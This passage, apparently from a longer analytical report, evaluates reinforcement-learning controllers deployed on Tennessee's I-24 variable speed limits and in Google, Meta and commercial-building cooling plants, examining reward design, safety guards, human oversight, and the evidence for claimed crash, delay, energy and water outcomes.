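- **Adaptability** is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Safety** depends on the sign's limit a and the limit d at the next gantry downstream. If a is more than 10 mph above d, the term is −2(a − d)/10. The controller earns a positive reward for posting 50 before a 40, 60 before a 50, or 70 before a 60 or another 70. If the next sign shows 30, posting 30 or 40 earns nothing either way.
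- **Mobility** is (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1), where v is the traffic's actual speed, capped at 70 mph. It rises from 0 when traffic is stationary to 1 at 70.

The reward terms are on different scales, so a term with a small weight can outweigh one with a large weight. Mobility has the largest weight and adaptability the smallest, but if traffic is moving at 33 mph and the controller posts 40, the adaptability penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2, about eleven times the weighted mobility term of about 0.18.

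| Term | Weight | Most extreme value | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.2 | −10 | −2.0 |
| Safety, penalty for 70 before 30 | 0.3 | −8 | −2.4 |
| Mobility | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Mobility affects the choice even less than the 0.18 implies. The term depends on how fast traffic is moving, so at that moment the controller gets 0.18 whatever limit it posts. A higher limit increases the term only if traffic later speeds up, and in training 95 per cent of drivers ignored the signs. Even if posting 40 mph brought traffic up to 70 mph, the weighted mobility term would rise by about 0.32 a minute, and that gain would take more than six minutes to offset one minute's penalty.

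The safety term also promotes mobility. Whenever it gives a positive reward, the rewarded limit is the highest one that avoids a drop of more than 10 mph, so on an open road it rewards the controller for posting 70 mph. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shorter queues in their simulations to the reward's emphasis on mobility, but the weight of 0.5 is poor evidence for this. Training another policy without the mobility term would be a better test.

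*MARVEL* sets the three weights by hyperparameter search, trying different settings and keeping those that perform best. The 2025 paper describes the same three terms and refers readers to *MARVEL* for the weights. Such a search is a reasonable way to find a policy that works, but it cannot show how much delay drivers in Tennessee would accept in exchange for approaching a queue more safely.

### The action mask and the guards

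The safety term discourages sudden drops in the limit but does not prevent them. In simulation, the trained policy broke the 10 mph rule an average of up to two times per three-hour run. The rule comes from the federal *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, so the designers enforced it as a hard constraint with an action mask.

The policy's neural network gives each of the five speed limits a probability. The mask then removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one downstream, and the controller draws at random from the rest, in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if the next sign downstream shows 30 mph and the network gives 10 per cent to 30, 30 per cent to 40 and 60 per cent to the higher limits, the mask leaves only 30 and 40, and their probabilities rise to 25 and 75 per cent.

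This works because the downstream gantries set their limits first, so each controller can set a limit that leads into the next one. A driver approaching a queue can then see limits of 60, 50, 40 and 30 mph over about a mile and a half. In the simulations, the mask eliminated violations and made almost no difference to queues or speed variation.

After the mask, three safety guards can still change the limit.

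| Rule | Who required it | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| No drop of more than 10 mph between gantries | Federal manual | Masks higher limits before the policy chooses |
| Limits close to actual traffic speed | State traffic management centre | Adjusts some choices of 30 and 70 |
| No limit above the local maximum | State, or centre operators during roadworks | Lowers the limit to the maximum |
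| No single high limit between two lower ones | Local design requirements | Lowers the one in the middle |

The speed-matching guard acts only when the policy picks the lowest limit, 30 mph, or the highest, 70 mph. If the policy picks 30 while traffic is moving at 44 mph, the guard rounds that speed up to 50 and posts it, or posts a lower limit if 50 would break the 10 mph rule. If the policy picks 70 on a crowded road, the guard also replaces the limit with the traffic's speed, rounded up.

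The traffic management centre wanted this rule so that staff could easily explain the limits to drivers. Zhang and colleagues accept that it rules out "more exotic wave dissipation designs". To dissolve a stop-and-go wave, a controller may have to slow drivers well before they reach it, where the road looks clear, so that fewer cars arrive while the jam breaks up. SPECIALIST, a Dutch system, did this on 14 km of the A12 motorway and resolved nearly 80 per cent of the waves it acted on.

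Tennessee may not have given up much by choosing limits that drivers could understand, because some methods of keeping a motorway flowing work only if most drivers obey, which *MARVEL* describes as unlikely in the southern United States. The paper also compares two training methods and warns that drivers would come to distrust the policy produced by one of them, which often displayed a 70 mph limit above jammed traffic.

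The last guard removes what the designers call a bounce in the speed limits, such as 30, then 60, then 50. The 2024 paper's formula lowers the 60 to 30, the lower of its two neighbours, while the 2025 formula lowers it to 50, the higher one, which slows drivers less.

The guard for maximum limits runs after every controller has chosen a limit, so it can create a sharp drop between neighbouring signs. Suppose an operator caps one gantry at 50 mph for roadworks while traffic is flowing freely. The controller upstream has already chosen 70 mph, based on the policy's original choice of 70 for the capped gantry. Drivers would then face a 20 mph drop, unless the operator had also capped the signs before it. SmartWay, the software that runs the signs, checks every set of limits before posting it and ought to catch this, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain what it does with a set that fails.

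### What the 98 per cent counts

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the policy operates "up to 98% of the time", and the guards override it for the rest. The full results vary a good deal with the time of day and the choice of gantries.

| Gantries and hours | Policy's choice stood, westbound | Policy's choice stood, eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All gantries, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
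| Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Only gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The 98 per cent figure excludes the gantries where the state set a lower maximum, mostly near downtown Nashville. When traffic is light, the policy selects 70 mph at these gantries and the guard lowers it to 65 or 55 every time. There are six such gantries westbound and four eastbound in the 2024 paper, and six in each direction in the 2025 paper. Excluding them is defensible because the overrides are predictable and harmless, but it raises the westbound figure by 17 percentage points.

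An all-day average also includes many hours when the road is clear and the right limit is 70 mph, so the peak figures are more informative. In peak eastbound traffic, the guards changed more than one in eight decisions even on the gantries with a 70 mph maximum, mostly to match the limit to the traffic.

None of these figures counts the action mask as an override. If the network strongly favours 60 and the mask leaves only 30 and 40, the result still counts as the policy's choice. The table therefore can't show how often the policy would have broken the federal rule without the mask.

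### What operators can change

Operators watch the road and record incidents in SmartWay, which sends traffic data to the policy's software and posts the speed limits it returns. They can impose a temporary maximum, for example during roadworks, but they do not approve individual limits. The 67 signs update every 30 seconds, so operators would have to approve 134 limits a minute.

People have more control over the corridor's other functions. Technicians enter which lanes are blocked before the system puts red crosses over them. When a crash diverts traffic onto a parallel road, the system recommends new signal timings there and emails the cities concerned, which must confirm the change.

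Neither the Vanderbilt papers nor the state's report describes a switch that operators could use to return the speed signs to the old rules. The rule-based program was still running in June 2024, but only for comparison. More of the oversight happens before a new version goes live. Vanderbilt runs each release on live data for about a month without letting it control the signs. The release must then pass an acceptance test with the state's own software. The project had made 16 releases by December 2024.

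Castro and Barbour conclude that technicians rarely changed or ignored the system's suggestions, but the evidence is thin. Four staff members gave interviews, and only one, a morning-shift operator, answered the questions about suggestions. That operator said the system routinely gave the expected response. The questions also covered the months before 8 March 2024, when rules still set the speed limits. The report gives no count of changed or ignored suggestions.

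The interviews are better evidence that operators found a use for the system that its designers had not planned. Operators began checking the nearest camera whenever they saw an unexpectedly low limit, because they had noticed that it often meant a crash. One said they now spotted some crashes before the police received a call. Another complained that the central software lagged when many windows were open.

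Zhang and colleagues identified 546 unusual slowdowns in the first half of 2024. On average, the reinforcement learning policy lowered the speed limit less than a minute after a slowdown began, compared with just over two minutes under the rules. The control centre recorded 337 of the slowdowns, more than nine minutes after they began.

### Are the warnings right?

The I-24 MOTION project uses 276 high-definition cameras to track individual vehicles along four miles of the road. Zhang and colleagues used its data to check the warnings on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The camera data is much more detailed than the data from the radar sensors that feed the policy.

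The researchers simulated drivers' journeys through the recorded traffic. If a driver's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the driver passed it. If a gantry showed 30 but the driver stayed above 40 mph, they counted the warning as false.

| Controller | Data it used | Data used to score it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
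| RL | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| RL | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rules | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| RL | Cameras | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The RL policy missed 11.4 per cent of the slowdowns that the cameras recorded, while the old rules missed 25.6 per cent, with almost the same share of false warnings. This is the best evidence that RL improved on the old system, because both programs received the same data on the same mornings. But the rules were not controlling the signs, so the test cannot show how drivers would have responded if they had been.

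The test also suits the policy's training. The adaptability term penalises any sign that does not show 30 once traffic falls to 35 mph, which strongly encourages the policy to show 30 early. Showing 30 early makes correct warnings more likely, and it rarely counts as a false warning because a warning is false only if traffic stays above 40 mph.

In the first row of the table, the policy seems to catch nearly every slowdown, but it is scored with the same radar that it uses to make decisions. That radar averages speeds across lanes and over time, so it misses some of the same short slowdowns that the policy does. Evaluations of similar systems could overstate performance in the same way.

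Better sensors would also help. The policy's correct warnings rose to 94.0 per cent when it used camera data, and to 96.1 per cent when each lane could also have its own limit. However, separate limits doubled the share of false warnings, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. The state requires the same limit across all lanes, although the equipment could show different ones.

### Did crashes fall?

A correct warning prevents a crash only if drivers react to it. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before the signs went live with crashes in the year after, from June 2023 to June 2024. They counted the system as active when the nearest sign showed a speed below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out when the system would have been active.

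| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| System active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| System inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

According to the abstract, the system reduced the crash rate by 26 per cent. The paper never derives this number, but it appears to be 14 plus 12. The reasoning would be that, without the signs, crashes during active periods would also have risen by 12 per cent. That could be true, since traffic grew by 6.6 per cent and crashes also rose on nearby motorways, but the reasoning assumes that crashes near queues grow at the same rate as crashes on open road. Even on that assumption, the reduction is closer to 24 per cent, because 15.8 is 24 per cent below the 20.7 that a 12 per cent rise would have produced.

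The total number of crashes hardly changed. There were about 31 fewer crashes during active periods over the year, and if crashes happen independently, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless states in its headline that the system "led to" a 14 per cent reduction, and it omits the rise during inactive periods.

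This comparison also provides very little evidence about RL, because the old rules ran the signs for more than eight of the twelve months after the launch and the RL policy ran them for less than four. Castro and Barbour break down their own crash figures by phase and compare each phase with the average for the same dates in earlier years.

| Phase | Controller | All primary crashes | Rear-end collisions |
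|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2023 | Rules | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023 to February 2024 | Rules | −1% | 0% |
| March to December 2024 | RL | −16% | −23% |

Primary crashes fell more in the first summer of the rules than in the RL months. Season, traffic, lane signs and drivers' familiarity with the gantries also changed between phases, so the large difference between the last two rows may not be due to RL.

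The state chose not to switch the signs off for a test because it did not want to deprive the public of their possible benefits. Alternating the rules and the policy week by week, much like VivaCity's A/B test in Manchester, would have kept the signs on and given a much clearer comparison of the two.

Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier one, fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month in the Vanderbilt data, too large a change to put down to chance. In *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a state-sponsored University of Tennessee study, Gu and Han (2025) found a much smaller fall of 13.8 per cent after the signs went up. They also found 14.0 per cent fewer rear-end crashes and 18.1 per cent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, though Castro and Barbour found that serious injuries rose slightly.

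(The federal summary of Gu and Han's study, U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), gives 18.1 per cent as the fall in all crashes. In the study itself, crashes that only damaged property, by far the most common kind, fell by 3.8 per cent.)

The crash records may explain part of the disagreement. Over about five months, the control centre's database contained only 56 per cent of the crashes that the MOTION cameras detected, and the police database contained 45 per cent. The centre also got better at noticing crashes once it had the signs, which would make the later period look worse than it was.

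### What happened to journey times

Castro and Barbour conclude that travel times stayed about the same while traffic grew by 8 per cent, and count this as a success. Across the whole period since June 2023, the average eastbound trip rose from 22.9 to 23.2 minutes. The RL months look a little worse, as the average rose from 22.9 to 23.6 minutes eastbound and from 21.9 to 23.5 westbound.

The westbound trip time of 24.4 minutes in the report's overall table is probably a mistake. The table shows the trip shortening from 24.4 to 23.1 minutes while average speed fell from 63.7 to 61.8 mph, and a lower average speed should mean a longer trip.

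Gu and Han's results are less favourable. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation summary, they found that the average westbound trip rose from 26 to 32.5 minutes after the signs went live, then stayed there. Eastbound trips rose from 23.9 to 25.3 minutes. Westbound traffic had grown by 10.3 per cent, which would account for some of the increase. But Gu and Han found that peak congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think this is probably because the system lowers limits early and cautiously.

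It is still uncertain whether drivers obey the signs. Castro and Barbour read the fall in westbound speeds as evidence that drivers comply, but heavier traffic would also slow them down. In 2023, two operators thought drivers were responding well. Gu and Han worry that commuters will learn to ignore the limits if nobody enforces them, and recommend targeted policing or speed cameras during congestion.

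### The value of a life and the value of a minute

The state's benefit-cost analysis assigns dollar values to safety and speed, whose trade-off is only implicit in the controller's reward. It estimates that fewer crashes are worth $29.8 million a year and less delay $1.6 million, so safety accounts for about 95 per cent of the total.

Most of that follows from the values the federal government sets for such studies. Preventing one death is valued at $13.2 million and an hour of a person's time at about $24, so preventing one death is worth as much as saving 550,000 hours. The road carries roughly 56 million trips a year. With 1.7 people in each vehicle, adding 21 seconds to every trip for a year would cancel out the value of saving one life.

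Castro and Barbour estimated how many crashes the project prevented by comparing the change on I-24 with the change on two nearby motorways, I-65 and I-40.

| Severity | Prevented per year | Value of each | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | $13,200,000 | $13.2 million |
| Serious injury | −7 | $1,254,700 | −$8.4 million |
| Minor injury | 76 | $246,900 | $18.7 million |
| Possible injury | 46 | $118,000 | $5.4 million |
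| Damage only | 154 | $5,300 | $0.8 million |

Nearly half of the benefit, $13.2 million, comes from one prevented death. I-24 had 22 fatal crashes in the two and a half years before the signs, or 8.8 a year, and 8 in the year after. The analysis rounds 8.8 up to 9 and the figure for the other roads down from 7.2 to 7, which gives one death prevented. Without the rounding, the same method gives 0.56 deaths prevented, worth $7.3 million. One more fatal crash in the year after would have removed the $13.2 million and cut the project's benefit-cost ratio from 4.98 to about 2.8.

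The delay figure is just as fragile, because it depends on the baseline year. The yearly cost of delay was $23.6 million in 2021, when the pandemic was still affecting traffic, $49.1 million in 2022, and $38.2 million in the year after the signs went live. Compared with 2021 alone, the project would seem to have cost drivers $14.5 million a year, but compared with 2022 alone it would seem to have saved them $10.9 million. The analysis also counts delay only when traffic is at least 20 mph below its free-flowing speed, so it leaves out the time drivers lose when a sign slows them from 70 to 55 mph.

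Gu and Han estimate a return of $1.13 for every dollar, while the state estimates $4.98. They assumed a 10-year life and a 7 per cent discount rate, while the state assumed 15 years and 3.1 per cent. Applying Gu and Han's assumptions to the state's benefits lowers the state's estimate to about $3 per dollar. Much of the remaining gap comes from crash savings, which Gu and Han estimate at $10.1 million a year, about a third of the state's figure.

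Neither ratio measures the value of RL, because the state's $74.5 million in costs is mainly for gantries, signs and sensors, which the old rules needed as well. The decision-support software, including the policy, cost $5.8 million. Nobody has measured how many crashes and how much delay RL prevented beyond what the old rules would have, so an evaluator can't yet judge whether it was worth the money.

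Not all the evaluators were independent of the project. Vanderbilt developed the policy and produced the crash and warning figures that the state's report relies on. The engineering firm Stantec evaluated the project while helping the state manage its grant. Gu and Han were more independent, but they found the data hard to get because outside consultants and contractors held much of it. They recommend a central system for sharing it.

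Castro and Barbour mainly advise other states to finish installing and checking the sensors before developing a model. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) repeats this advice. Following it would also give evaluators a reliable record of traffic from before the signs. Gu and Han had to use speed data from an outside supplier because the old radar could not provide a reliable record.

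## Data centre cooling: energy, water and uptime

Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre must remove continuously. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at 30 to 40 per cent of the energy a typical data centre uses. The owner wants a smaller electricity bill, users want the servers to stay up, and technicians want a plant they can run without constant attention. Neighbours may depend on the river or aquifer that supplies the cooling water.

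### From advice to direct control

Google (2016) announced that machine learning from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40 per cent. The system only recommended settings, which operators vetted and carried out.

Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, explain that the next step came from those operators' feedback. The operators had learned some better practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. They wanted to know whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

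By August 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. Of the combinations that stay within the safety limits, the software picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. It then sends instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them and carries them out.

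A site can receive 288 sets of instructions a day, one every five minutes, and nobody approves each one. When operators vetted recommendations, they could reject one for a reason missing from the software, such as a pump that sounded wrong. Under direct control, they can act on such knowledge only by tightening a limit beforehand or taking the plant out of AI control.

One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, said it was amazing to see the system use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Although the surprise was welcome, it shows that the plant could adopt a strategy before its operators expected it.

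### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that replaced the check on each action.

| When it applies | Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Uncertainty estimation | Discards actions if the software has low confidence in them |
| Before an action | Two-layer verification | Checks actions in the cloud, then again at the site |
| Throughout | Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the plant in contact |
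| Throughout | Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety limits |
| After a violation | Automatic failover | Puts the system into a neutral state |
| During a failover | Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes to the equipment |
| After AI control ends | Rules and heuristics | Run the plant in the conventional way |
| At any time | Human override | Takes precedence over any AI action |

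Operators define the safety limits that the cloud software uses. The local control system applies its own limits, so a bug in the cloud software alone should not push the plant outside them. If a violation happens anyway, the failover ends it, and the conventional rules can take over. A person can also turn off AI control at any time.

Both checks compare an action with preset limits, so they would not stop an action that kept the servers cool but wasted water unless someone had set a limit on water. If both checks rely on the same temperature reading, a faulty sensor could also make both wrong. Gamble and Gao do not explain what the neutral state is or what happens if the cloud connection fails. They also do not report the number of rejected actions, failovers or overrides, whereas the designers of Tennessee's speed limit controller published how often each guard changed a decision.

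### What improved by 30 per cent

Google measured the controller's performance in kilowatts per ton, the electrical power needed for each ton of cooling. A ton is a rate of heat removal equal to about 3.5 kW. A 30 per cent improvement would bring a plant that needed 0.60 kW per ton down to 0.42.

When direct control began, the improvement over the historical baseline was 12 per cent. Nine months later it was around 30 per cent, and the number of training examples had grown from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the additional data, and they may be right. However, their graph plots performance over the previous twelve months, and the system had been in place for less time than that. If the average includes months before direct control, part of the rise could come from those months dropping out of the average.

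The baseline is also unclear. Gamble and Gao describe it as performance before AI control, which could mean before the advisory system or only before the software took over. In the first case, the 30 per cent includes any energy the advisory system had already saved. They do not mention any adjustment for weather or server load, although both affect how much energy a ton of cooling takes.

Google kept the controller within a narrower operating range to make it safer and more reliable, and accepted smaller energy savings as a result. It did not publish how much smaller. The difference cannot be estimated by comparing the reported savings of 40 per cent in 2016 and 30 per cent in 2018, because the first figure was a maximum for cooling energy and the second was an average for energy per ton. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured, which would have lowered energy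 use but made the limits less cautious.

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that such figures may tell other operators little about what they could save. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says critics faulted the 40 per cent claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. It also cites a peer-reviewed paper by Zhan and colleagues, whose RL controller achieved savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre.

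Google's more recent publications add little information about the cooling controller. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) discusses the efficiency of Google's chips, software and data centres at length, but its sections on efficiency and water do not mention the controller. It is unclear, then, how widely Google still uses it or what it saves.

Further savings at Google would be small relative to its total electricity use. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* gives the company's average power usage effectiveness as 1.09 in 2025. This is all the energy a data centre uses divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment, so Google's overhead was 0.09 units for every unit that reached the equipment. Even if cooling accounted for the whole overhead, cutting it by another 30 per cent would save only about 2.5 per cent of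 the total, whereas Google's data centre electricity use grew by 27 per cent in 2024. At a data centre with the industry average of 1.54, the same cut could save up to 10.5 per cent.

### Was it reinforcement learning?

Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". Their description also fits *model predictive control*, in which a controller uses a model to forecast how the plant will respond, picks the best plan, and repeats this a few minutes later. Either method could use a network that predicts the energy use of each possible action.

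In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) will not count Google's system as confirmed RL unless a public primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control. The survey is somewhat inconsistent, because the same passage describes a later project as building on Google's earlier RL for data centres.

That later project provides the best evidence on the other side. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call the core RL algorithm in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* "similar to the one used for controlling the cooling in Google's data centers". Their networks estimate the average power a plant will draw over a set period after a given action, and the controller searches for the action with the lowest estimate among those predicted to be safe. The networks are retrained every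 day on data that includes the results of the controller's actions. Luo and colleagues regard this daily cycle as a form of policy iteration, a standard RL method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

They name two main differences from the data centre system. Their system controls several chillers, so it has many more possible actions and constraints, and it has to handle demand that changes as people come and go. Neither difference concerns how the controller learns. Google's system was probably RL, but the evidence for this is the word "similar" in a paper about other buildings. Rawat's stricter standard makes sense for a survey meant to include only confirmed deployments.

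Other surveys use the term "reinforcement learning" (RL) more loosely. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes Google's system as RL without discussing whether it qualifies. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) goes further and includes a data centre controller that uses model predictive control, with a simple linear model that it learns by trying small, safe changes to fans and water valves.

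The label affects how much credit RL deserves for Google's savings. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* reports that model predictive control cut costs by 17.9 per cent at Google's data centres, and calls that result rigorously documented. The smaller figure therefore has better evidence, but it is credited to model predictive control rather than RL.

### Meta's simulator-trained controller

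Meta describes its own cooling controller as RL and has published more about how it was trained. Most of Meta's data centres at the time drew in outside air, cooled or humidified it with water when necessary, and blew it past the servers. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the policy sets only the airflow, while conventional control keeps the supply air between 18 and 30°C and its relative humidity between 13 and 80 per cent.

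Meta trained its policy in a physics-based simulator of the building to avoid having a half-trained policy experiment on live servers. Training starts from a situation that real sensors recorded. The software tries different airflow settings, and the simulator predicts the resulting conditions and the reward for each. The software then trains the policy to choose the settings with the best rewards in similar situations. The policy can also train on conditions that the building has never experienced.

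The policy's performance depends on the simulator's accuracy, and Meta (2022) published two tests of it. In the first, the simulator reproduced 15 days around a severe winter storm in Texas, when the outdoor temperature fell to −2°F (−19°C), and predicted the supply air temperature with an average error of 0.5°F. In the second, on 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 1.3°F. These errors are small, but a heatwave would be a harder test than a cold storm for a policy that saves energy by reducing airflow, because servers are more likely to overheat. Overheating also depends on the temperature of the air in the aisle in front of the servers, which can be warmer than the supply air if hot exhaust leaks back.

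In 2021 Meta gave the policy direct control of the airflow in one data centre region. Over the next couple of years, the region used 20 per cent less energy for the supply fans and 4 per cent less water on average, and Meta reports that temperatures never went outside their limits. The fan saving is not comparable with Google's figures, which cover cooling as a whole. A fan's power rises roughly with the cube of the air it moves, so moving about 7 per cent less air is enough to save 20 per cent of the energy.

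Meta describes the reward as efficiency in energy or water use, with conditions that keep the servers from getting too warm, but gives no formula or weights. This omission matters less than it would for many other controllers, because moving less air saves fan energy all year and also saves water whenever the air needs evaporative cooling or humidifying. The conflict is between those savings and the temperature of the servers. Meta also doesn't describe a human override or a fallback, although the original control system's airflow setting was still available for comparison.

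Meta was extending the controller to its other existing data centres in 2024. Its article *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended it to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet. The article repeats the pilot's figures and gives no results from the wider rollout, where savings could differ with the climate.

Most of Meta's newest AI data centres use liquid as well as air for cooling. They pump a mixture of water and glycol past the chips, cool it in heat exchangers and reuse it for up to ten years. Meta estimates that a typical site with dry coolers, which release the heat to the air without evaporating water, uses less water in a year than a couple of restaurants.

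### Electricity against water

Evaporating water carries heat away, which leaves less for refrigeration equipment to remove. Google estimates that in many places water cooling reduces a data centre's energy use by about 10 per cent compared with air cooling. However, the evaporated water is no longer available to others nearby.

A rough calculation shows how a controller might choose between using water and electricity for cooling. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. A dry refrigeration unit that moved four units of heat for each unit of electricity would need 0.17 kWh to remove the same heat, which would cost about 1.4 cents at $0.08 a kWh. Leaving aside pumps and fans, a controller that minimised the combined water and electricity bill would evaporate water whenever it cost less than about $14 a cubic metre, while one that counted only electricity would do so at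 any price. If the utility charged $3 a cubic metre all year, both controllers would evaporate water even in a drought.

The company pays for electricity and water, but its bills don't reflect all the harm that using them causes. Emissions from power stations affect people everywhere, while a water shortage affects the people and wildlife that share the watershed. A site with plentiful water and a coal-heavy grid may do less harm by evaporating more water to save electricity. Generating electricity often uses water too, so saving electricity may also save water elsewhere.

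Google decides whether to cool with water mainly when it designs a data centre, before any controller is running. It assesses the local watershed and, where the water source is at high risk, uses air cooling or recycled water. Vahdat and colleagues give Mesa in Arizona, Waltham Cross in England and Canelones in Uruguay as examples. Google acknowledges that using water to save energy at other sites will increase its water footprint. In 2024, 72 per cent of the fresh water it withdrew came from sources at low risk of depletion or scarcity.

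The company also pays for projects that return water to rivers and aquifers or reduce its use. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) reports replenishing about 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, or 78 per cent of the company's freshwater consumption, up from 4.5 billion gallons and 64 per cent in 2024. Those figures imply that consumption rose from about 7.0 to 9.9 billion gallons, or roughly 40 per cent in a year. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) likewise reports record water and electricity use in 2025. The company-wide percentage is also a poor measure of the effect on any one place, since water replenished in one state does not restore supplies in another.

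A controller could account for local water scarcity if its reward gave weight to water use, but neither Google nor Meta has published such a weight. Gamble and Gao describe the objective as minimising energy use within safety limits and do not mention water consumption. Meta includes water in its description of the reward but does not give its weight.

The research literature has the same gap. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) examined 28 studies of data centre control methods and found none that accounted for water. Only three of the studies reported results from a production facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the count could have missed a study that mentions water only in the full text. Ullah and colleagues also point out that the people affected by water withdrawals have no part in the optimisation.

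One proposal is for developers to report water use and local water stress alongside energy savings. A company could go further and penalise water use more heavily in the controller's reward during a drought, or set a hard limit on a site's daily water withdrawals. Either would work only at sites with equipment that can cool the servers while evaporating less water, and would raise the company's electricity bill on the hottest days.

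## Chiller plants in two commercial buildings: energy under 83 constraints

Google owns its data centres, so the company that trained the cooling controller also paid for the electricity and bore the risk to the servers. Google worked with DeepMind again on the next trials, which took place in buildings that other organisations ran. One chiller plant cooled several buildings at a university, and the other cooled a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane, which supplies building control systems, was the partner at both sites.

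Luo and colleagues' controller, BCOOLER, cut the two plants' energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent compared with Trane's conventional controller. Its reward included only energy. The interests of students, shopkeepers, residents and patients counted only through 83 limits, 59 on the controller's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed.

### What the controller could change

A chiller plant chills water and pumps it through a building, where it cools and dries the air. The water comes back warmer, and a chiller, which works like a large refrigerator, moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water. That loop carries the heat to outdoor cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates. In cold weather, some plants can use free cooling, which cools the water without running the chiller's compressor.

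Engineers normally write fixed rules to run a chiller plant. Trane's rules, called the Sequence of Operations, determine which equipment to switch on and set the *setpoints*, the targets for simpler control loops. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes several places where RL can fit into such a system, from tuning a single loop to replacing it. BCOOLER chose setpoints and left the loops in place. As a safeguard, the building management system could check and change BCOOLER's actions before they reached the equipment.

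At one of the two sites, BCOOLER's actions consisted of 12 settings.

| Equipment | Settings | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers | Water temperature at each of three chillers | 40 to 52°F |
| Chillers | Number running | 0 to 3 |
| Cooling towers | Water temperature | 40 to 100°F |
| Cooling towers | Number running | 1 to 3 |
| Condenser pumps | Flow | 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute |
| Condenser pumps | Number running | 1 to 3 |
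| Chilled-water pumps | Pressure difference | 12.5 to 20 psi |
| Chilled-water pumps | Number running | 1 to 3 |
| Free cooling | Water temperature | 42 to 52°F |
| Free cooling | Number of chillers in this mode | 0 to 3 |

These settings affect one another. Making the condenser water colder takes more power at the cooling towers but less at the chillers. Making the chilled water warmer saves power at the chillers, but the extra power used by the pumps may exceed that saving, according to a Trane manual on ManualsOnline. A controller can make these trade-offs without anyone choosing a weight, because all the terms are in kilowatt-hours.

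The occupants' interests have no such common unit. They also differ, but the chillers feed a shared pipe, so everyone gets water at about the same temperature. If the clinic needs colder water than the shops, a limit that suits the clinic makes the chillers use more energy to supply the whole complex, while one that suits the shops may leave the clinic too humid.

### Why the reward counted only energy

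The usual way to include the occupants would be a soft constraint, which penalizes every reading outside its limit. Somebody would then have to decide, for example, how many extra kilowatt-hours to use to avoid five minutes of water that is one degree too warm. Luo and colleagues found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values". They do not say whom they asked, but they describe a closely related difficulty with the facility managers, who could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but could not list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone express them all mathematically.

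The managers had never needed a list of limits, because Trane's rules specified what the equipment should do and left most limits unstated. The team worked out the 83 limits from many discussions with Trane and the managers, and from its own earlier projects.

The 59 action limits are hard constraints that the software can check before it sends an action. A simple one might be that a chiller's setpoint must not exceed 42°F. The 24 observation limits apply to what happens after the action, such as the highest reading of a particular sensor over the following minutes. Weather and demand also affect those readings, so checking an action beforehand can't guarantee that the limits will be met. The team accepted a small number of violations but never quantified how much a violation mattered.

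Some of the limits were complicated. One had this form:

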